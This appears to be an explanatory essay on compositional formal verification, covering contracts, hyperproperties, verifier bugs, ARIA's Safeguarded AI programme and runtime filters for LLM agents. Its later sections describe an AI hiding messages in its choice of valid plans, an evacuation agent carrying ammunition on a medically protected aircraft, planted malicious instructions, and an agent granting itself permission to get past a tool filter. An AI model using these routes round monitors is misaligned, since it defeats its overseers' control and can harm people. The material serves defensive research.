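Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify the interface itself. Their paper is a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, to interpret scenes or help with planning. An interface should specify units and coordinates, how long a reading stays valid, how uncertain it is, and what the component reports when it can't determine the answer. Otherwise a planner may treat "no pedestrian detected" as "no pedestrian", even if the camera was blocked.

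They also want proofs about transformations, the steps that convert one representation into another. A drone's perception system might turn an image into the statement "the landing area is flat, with probability 90%". If the conversion drops the probability, the planner receives a well-formed statement that is stronger than the evidence supports, and every later proof relies on it. A transformation proof would show that the conversion preserves the uncertainty and the positions of objects.

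Neural networks have a version of this problem because their inputs are lists of numbers, while the system's specification is about speeds, distances and switches. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this the embedding gap. For example, a program may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. To save time, engineers usually let the verifier consider every number from 0 to 1, so it may report a counterexample at 0.97, which stands for neither "yes" nor "no". The paper describes Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the specification in the problem's terms and defines the encoding. Its compiler generates the queries for the verifier. This prevents errors in translating the specification by hand, but the engineer still has to define the encoding correctly.

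### The model leaves out an interaction

Suppose the car's battery supplies 12 V, and the voltage falls by 0.05 V for every ampere drawn. The distance sensor needs at least 10 V. Starting the brake pump draws 60 A, which lowers the voltage to 9 V and makes the sensor restart. The controller's contract assumes that a reading is always available. During the restart there is no reading, so the contract no longer requires the controller to keep braking. The sensor and the pump each worked when tested alone, and neither contract specifies voltage or current.

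The remedy is to add the voltage to the model. The sensor's contract then assumes at least 10 V, and the battery's contract guarantees this only up to 40 A. The pump draws 60 A, so the proof correctly fails. The engineers could give the sensor its own battery, which removes the interaction, just as seL4 stops programs from overwriting each other's memory.

Nobody can prove that a model includes every physical interaction. Vin and colleagues describe components in a language where each component can receive information and affect the world only through declared interfaces. This rules out hidden connections in the simulated car, but a real car's parts can also affect each other through shared wiring, heat and vibration. Engineers have to look for these connections by testing the assembled system and studying past failures.

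Suppose a second car follows 15 m behind the first at the same speed, with equally good brakes. If its driver takes one second to react to the first car's braking, the second car travels 20 m before it starts to brake and hits the first car from behind. The safety proof is still valid because the specification covers only the gap in front. Extending it to the gap behind would require a model of the other driver, and researchers disagree about how to model people.

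### The property does not survive composition

Two components can each keep a secret and still leak it together. For example, if the secret is a single bit, the first component could output a random bit, and the second could output 1 if the secret differs from that bit and 0 if they are the same.

| Secret | Random bit | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
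| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so neither output alone reveals anything about the secret. But the two outputs are equal exactly when the secret is 0, so anyone who sees both learns the secret.

The leak happens because both components use the same random bit. *Compositional Synthesis of Leakage Resilient Programs* (2016) considers circuits that keep their secrets even if an attacker can read a limited number of internal values. It proves that two such circuits remain secure when they run in parallel, provided they share no random values. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Daryl McCullough showed the general problem in 1987: several standard definitions of secrecy can hold for each component but fail for the connected system.

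The contracts described so far can't express secrecy, because they apply to each trace separately. If a run outputs 1, we can't tell whether the output depended on the secret without comparing that run with others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore defines a hyperproperty as a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of traces. A component M satisfies an ordinary property P if M ⊆ P, and satisfies a hyperproperty H if M ∈ H. A one-second limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

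Refinement can also fail to preserve hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A supplier could deliver a version that always outputs the secret. By the usual rule, this version is a valid refinement because the original allowed everything it does, but it reveals the secret.

Some hyperproperties are easier to handle. For example, if a secret must never affect the output, two runs with the same public inputs but different outputs are enough to show a violation. A verifier can therefore run two copies of the system side by side and look for an invariant that relates them. Refinement also preserves requirements of this kind. However, pairing two copies of a system with 1,000 states produces a system with up to a million.

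Another approach is to require a stricter form of secrecy that still holds after composition. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* studies one called separability, which requires that any secret activity could have occurred alongside any public activity. Separability still holds when components form a chain or a feedback loop, whereas several weaker definitions can fail in a loop. If the random bit in the example counts as a secret input, the second component does not satisfy separability, because its two inputs determine its output. But separability also rules out useful systems in which public inputs affect secret data.

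*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) extends the contract algebra to hyperproperties. A hypercontract specifies a set of acceptable environments and a set of acceptable components, so it can express secrecy. For the two components above, the composed hypercontract allows the leaking system, so it fails a check against the requirement that the outputs reveal nothing about the secret.

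The quotient also works for hypercontracts. In the paper's example, the output must depend only on a public input P whenever an ordinary user has access. The designers already have one component that computes the right answer, f(P), when the secret is zero, and another that computes it when the secret is not zero. For other values of the secret, each may output anything, including the secret itself. The quotient gives the contract for the missing third component. One component that satisfies this contract passes on the first component's answer if the secret is zero and the second's if it isn't. The output is then always f(P), although this third component reads the secret and is built without any information about f.

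Computing with hypercontracts can take a lot of computation. One finite representation lists the largest components that a set allows. If two such lists have 10 entries each, their composition can have 100 entries and their quotient up to 10 billion. *Information-flow Interfaces and Security Lattices* (2024) describes a more specialised alternative, a contract that lists the forbidden flows of information between variables. The paper's examples include a communication system shared by several parts of a car.

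### The verifier is wrong

Neural network verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they can have bugs. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report a bug in Marabou, which came third that year. For some image transformers, Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which sometimes reported that no counterexample was possible when one was expected. The team behind a rival tool, α,β-CROWN, found the error.

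The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and subtracts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. They accept a valid counterexample over another tool's claimed proof, so nobody notices the mistake when every tool wrongly claims a proof.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. The order of operations can depend on the processor and the software library, and the standard file format for networks doesn't specify it.

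An attacker can exploit differences between the arithmetic a verifier assumes and the arithmetic the deployed network uses. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Rounding can also invalidate a verifier's guarantee when nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) by searching for images that a network misclassifies within regions where a verifier had declared it robust. For an untampered network, the danger is greatest when a property holds by a very small margin.

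One remedy is to use networks that compute with integers, because the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the numbers stay in range. Verifying these networks requires different methods, though. Another remedy would be to verify the code that actually runs, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that software verifiers struggle with programs of this size.

The best remedy for bugs in the verifier itself is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but showing that none exists is much harder. Marabou can record a tree of all the cases it considered, with a reason why each is impossible. This tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and recording it means turning off some of the features that make the verifier fast. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have built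 another in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. This checker calculates exactly but runs more slowly. A 2025 comparison of tools by Cordeiro and colleagues lists Marabou, but not the 2024 competition winner α,β-CROWN, as producing such proofs.

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose to shorten these proofs by splitting them. A tool merges similar neurons to make a smaller network. One proof shows that the smaller network overapproximates the original, and another shows that it has the required property. The researchers had not yet evaluated the method.

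Even a checked proof covers only the network described in the file. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, rounding in the car's computer can still make the network produce a different result.

### The model differs from reality

The proof that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² uses a model of the brakes, which may assume new pads. If worn pads slow the car at only 7.5 m/s², it needs 26.7 m to stop but has only 26 m in the worst case. Having the controller brake at a reading of 31 m instead of 30 m would restore safety, but someone first has to notice that the real brakes are weaker than the model.

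Ruchkin and colleagues ran into this problem with their underwater vehicle. They verified a simplified linear model, then tested the controller in a more detailed simulator. The vehicle's estimate of its heading lagged during turns, so they added a parameter to the model to represent the lag. Each addition makes the model cover more of the vehicle's behaviour but also makes it harder to verify, so they started with a simple model and extended it only as far as they could still verify it. The simulator stood in for the real vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show how well the linear model or the simulator matches a vehicle in the sea.

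Zheng and colleagues recommend conformance testing, which checks whether recorded behaviour is among the behaviours the model allows. One measured stop at 7.5 m/s² disproves the brake model. Good stops, however many, can't prove the model but can support a statistical bound. That bound won't cover pads older or hills steeper than those tested, so engineers have to keep measuring after the car goes on sale.

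### Which of these failures can more proof fix?

| Failure | What more proof can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | Establish safety under weaker assumptions | Measurements of the conditions in use |
| Mismatched meanings | Check units and conversions | A full definition of each signal |
| Omitted interaction | Check it once the model includes it | Tests of the assembled system |
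| Secret leaked jointly | Verify a hyperproperty of the whole system | A decision about what must stay secret, and from whom |
| Faulty verifier | Check each result independently | A model of the arithmetic the system really uses |
| Inaccurate physical model | Cover a wider range of physical behaviour | Measurements of the real system |

More proof works best against faulty verifiers, because the error lies in the mathematics or the software that carries it out. Mismatched meanings and joint leaks need a better specification before a proof can rule them out. For false assumptions and inaccurate models, a stronger proof can only widen the range of conditions in which the system is proved safe. Measurements have to show that the real conditions fall within that range, and the chance that they don't counts towards the system's total probability of failure.

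## Does the method extend to general-purpose AI agents?

Every system described so far has a fixed job, so engineers can at least try to define what it must never do. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that calls tools, which are programs that send messages, move files, run code or control equipment. The same agent may do someone's accounts and later edit a hospital's records, so nobody can write one specification for all its work. The model is also far too large for a neural network verifier.

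### Proving the plan instead of the planner

The most ambitious way around both problems comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier uses the world model to check each output against the specification. It produces a proof or, failing that, a limit on the probability of a violation.

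Suppose an AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for the generators on a power grid. The world model covers the possible demand and the behaviour of the power lines, and the specification forbids overloading any line. The grid follows the schedule only if the verifier can prove that no line will overload.

This proof is about the schedule and the grid. Advocates of the approach don't try to prove anything about the weights of the large network that wrote the schedule, so that network can be any size. As with AI-written proofs, nobody has to trust it. The size limit on network verification applies only if the output is itself a neural network, such as a controller.

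A plan that passes the check can still have effects that the specification doesn't cover. If a million schedules are all acceptable, an AI could send a hidden message of about 20 bits through its choice of schedule. Advocates suggest also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to answer. Few planning problems have a single correct answer, so in practice the verifier could limit the size of the hidden message but rarely eliminate it.

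### How the proposal uses decomposition

A large world model has to be built from parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a research programme for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He wanted a modelling language in which experts could connect separate models. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a model of the power grid.

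The programme also planned proofs that cover limited periods. A typical certificate would show that if condition A holds for a subsystem at one time, condition B holds at a later time with a probability in a stated range. This is a probabilistic version of the stage-chaining rule for long runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to deployment. The AI system may operate only for a limited time, after which it needs a new proof. If verification fails, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Each proof is easier because it covers less time. However, the system must end every period in a state from which the backup can take over, because some controllers, such as that of a moving car, can't simply be switched off. Black-box Simplex meets this condition by storing a safe plan at every step.

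Renewing the proof between deployments lowers the total risk only if engineers use the pause to compare the world model with new measurements and correct it. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. These chances accumulate, so a plan that is safe in the model is guaranteed only a 36.8% chance of staying safe in reality for 1,000 steps. Splitting those steps into ten deployments of 100, with a new proof before each, gives the same figure if the model is not corrected.

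### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about starting conditions would be very hard.

In a published reply to this and other objections, supporters argue that the model doesn't have to be exact, because an overapproximation is enough. They are right that incomplete science doesn't rule out proofs. The braking proof needed only a few limits, such as the largest sensor error and the weakest braking, and no theory of tyres. But limits wide enough to be certainly true can be too wide to prove anything, as they were for the room and its cooler. In the same reply, supporters restrict the approach to fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such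 as power grids and supply chains.

People are harder to model than power grids. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the people in a world model do anything within a set of possible behaviours, and proving the system safe for all of them. This can work for a robot among pedestrians, because a pedestrian's top speed usefully limits what the robot must allow for. But if the users of an AI that gives advice may react in any way, some reaction to any piece of advice leads to harm, so the verifier would have to reject all advice. Ruling out those reactions would take a reliable theory of how people respond to a persuasive AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues do not supply.

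Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI only has to predict what its own plan depends on, and it can correct its course along the way. A safety proof needs limits on everything that could go wrong, in a form that people can check.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that could help make a pathogen or a toxin. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a simpler test. For each protein that a virus codes for, a computer would check whether it could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets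 the virus in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but supporters consider it sound. It is sound only if it covers every way into a cell, but it checks only for interactions with proteins, and influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars. It also doesn't cover toxins. Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument, although a narrower screening rule might still be provable.

Promising a guarantee is consistent with planning to monitor the system while it runs, although critics have also called this inconsistent. The guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds.

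### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Dalrymple sketched a formula that limits the probability that someone suffers an injury that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. The formula is precise, but it relies on the world model both to define an injury and to work out what would have happened otherwise.

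The published reply is that nobody needs a general definition of safety, because engineers can list the states that the system must not enter in each application, such as an overloaded power line. Engineers already specify safety for physical systems this way, and it answers the objection for those systems. According to the same reply, the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

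That is a large concession, since general-purpose agents take instructions and report results in natural language. Supporters hope to cover a wide range of work by building many narrow systems with the same tools, but it is not yet known how much valuable work these would cover.

The concession also supports a broader complaint from critics, including Hatfield-Dodds. They say that advocates argue guarantees are important because general AI is dangerous, but use closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible. The 2024 paper does mix the two. Its examples include a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans" and a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely, but it gives no formula for either requirement.

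### What happened to the demonstration?

Critics also wanted to see a working example. The Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to provide one by building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within proven limits. Dalrymple planned to show it working in a field such as electricity or clinical trials. He hoped this would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

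In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before.

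According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, as of December 2026 the agency has also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects will finish. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The whole programme has a £59 million budget and ends in late 2027.

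Decomposition is still central to the plan. Ammann hopes to use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect, as a common language for differential equations, circuits and other kinds of model. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, several of them on this subject.

The critics were therefore right that the promised demonstration did not exist, though supporters were right that AI would soon do much of the work of writing proofs. ARIA has cancelled the round most likely to produce the demonstration, and the programme now concentrates on verifying what AI agents produce, especially software. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, similarly proposes having AI write verified code and deploying the code instead of the network. Hatfield-Dodds broadly likes the idea of verified software but thinks it can't compete with generally capable AI. Both positions are reasonable, because verified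 code can replace an agent, but only in tasks that somebody can specify.

### Compositional proofs without component specifications

Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and his colleagues had already identified a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as the need for "compositional verification without compositional specifications", because many AI components have no formal specification.

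Seshia's solution is to start from the whole system, where a requirement such as "the car never hits a pedestrian" is easier to state precisely. An algorithm can then split the system, in space or in time, and work out what each part must guarantee. The weakest assumption for the TaxiNet aircraft came from this kind of reasoning.

The method needs a specification for the whole system, and "be a good research assistant" is too vague to be one. But organisations do have precise rules for some things an agent might do, for example that patient records may go only to approved hospitals. We can work backwards from such a rule to a contract requiring the agent never to call a tool in a way that would break the rule.

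Nobody can prove that a large language model satisfies this contract, but a filter between the agent and its tools can enforce it. In the notation used for contracts, let P be the rule and F the set of behaviours that the filter allows. If F ⊆ P, then

M ∩ F ⊆ P

for every agent M, however badly it behaves. The filter has a contract of its own, which assumes that every action passes through it and that its information about the world is correct.

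### Filtering an agent's actions

Some methods check an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. In the drone study by Choi and colleagues, a language model translates a person's command into signal temporal logic, and a filter computes whether the drone can carry out each part. In one test with an impossible mission, ChatGPT-4o judged the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 were undecided. The filter correctly rejected all three models' translations. Newer models may judge feasibility better. The filter doesn't depend on that judgment, but it does depend on a correct translation.

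Other checks apply to each tool call as it happens. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. AgentSpec applies a developer's rules to individual calls, Progent restricts which tools an agent can use, and GuardAgent has a second model supervise the first. Kekatos and colleagues argue that checking calls one at a time misses violations spread over several calls.

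Their main example is an agent that organises medical evacuations:

1. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the accompanying text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each step can be legitimate by itself, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft that is under medical protection, so the monitor should refuse step 4.

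To catch such cases, the researchers split each rule into three parts, each with its own monitor. One checks places, which include locations on a map and the computers that may hold a record. Another checks timing, for example whether somebody gave permission beforehand. The third checks the content of texts. Each monitor reports that the rule is satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated, and the overall verdict is the worst of the three. The system first tries every call on a copy of its world model and carries it out only if the result is acceptable.

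The researchers tested the design on nine attacks and nine harmless runs.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 | 0 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 | 0 |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for single calls | 6 | 3 |

The last row tests the researchers' own imitation of AgentSpec, not the real product. They also wrote the attacks with their own rules in mind. In 400 randomly varied runs, the three monitors together missed no attack and blocked no harmless run, but these runs were variations on the same kinds of attack. Checking a call took about 5 microseconds on average.

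A further test used a real but small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the filter and in none of 12 with it. With so few runs, the true rate with the filter could still be as high as 24%.

In a larger experiment, a simple scripted planner had to deliver a casualty's record quickly, without access to the rules. The filter cut violations from 77% of 400 runs to zero. It also reduced deliveries from 100% to 85%, because in the other 15% of runs the planner could not reach any permitted hospital.

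The most instructive results came from attempts to get around the filter. Three tools, for creating, copying and summarising records, could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. In both cases the rules were correct, but the filter relied on false assumptions about its surroundings. The researchers fixed these faults and reran their experiments, but they can't claim to have found every such fault.

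Several agents working together could create another gap. If each had its own filter and history, one agent could open a connection and another could send a record through it, and neither history would contain the whole violation. A shared filter could catch this, and Kekatos and colleagues' design would allow one because it records who took each action.

### What can be proved about an agent?

The claim that no forbidden call takes effect is about the software around the model, so it can hold for any model, even a hostile one. The filter is small enough that proving it correct is realistic, but Kekatos and colleagues only tested theirs. Their timing monitor agreed with MonPoly, an established monitoring tool, at every point they compared. The other two monitors had no such independent check. The text monitor only looks for listed words, so an attacker can defeat it by rephrasing. An isolating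 kernel such as seL4 could support the assumption that the agent can reach the outside world only through the filter.

Claims about what the model itself will do have much weaker support. Tests are needed to measure how often it attempts something forbidden or finishes a task correctly, and the results may not apply to another model or kind of task. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing contracts for such models but note that the contracts only document assumptions and expected properties, and are not guarantees by themselves.

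A filter also can't make an agent succeed. The rules in the evacuation study can forbid a flight, but they can't express the liveness property that the casualty must eventually reach a surgeon. If the agent only gives advice, the filter has no tool call to block when a person follows bad advice.
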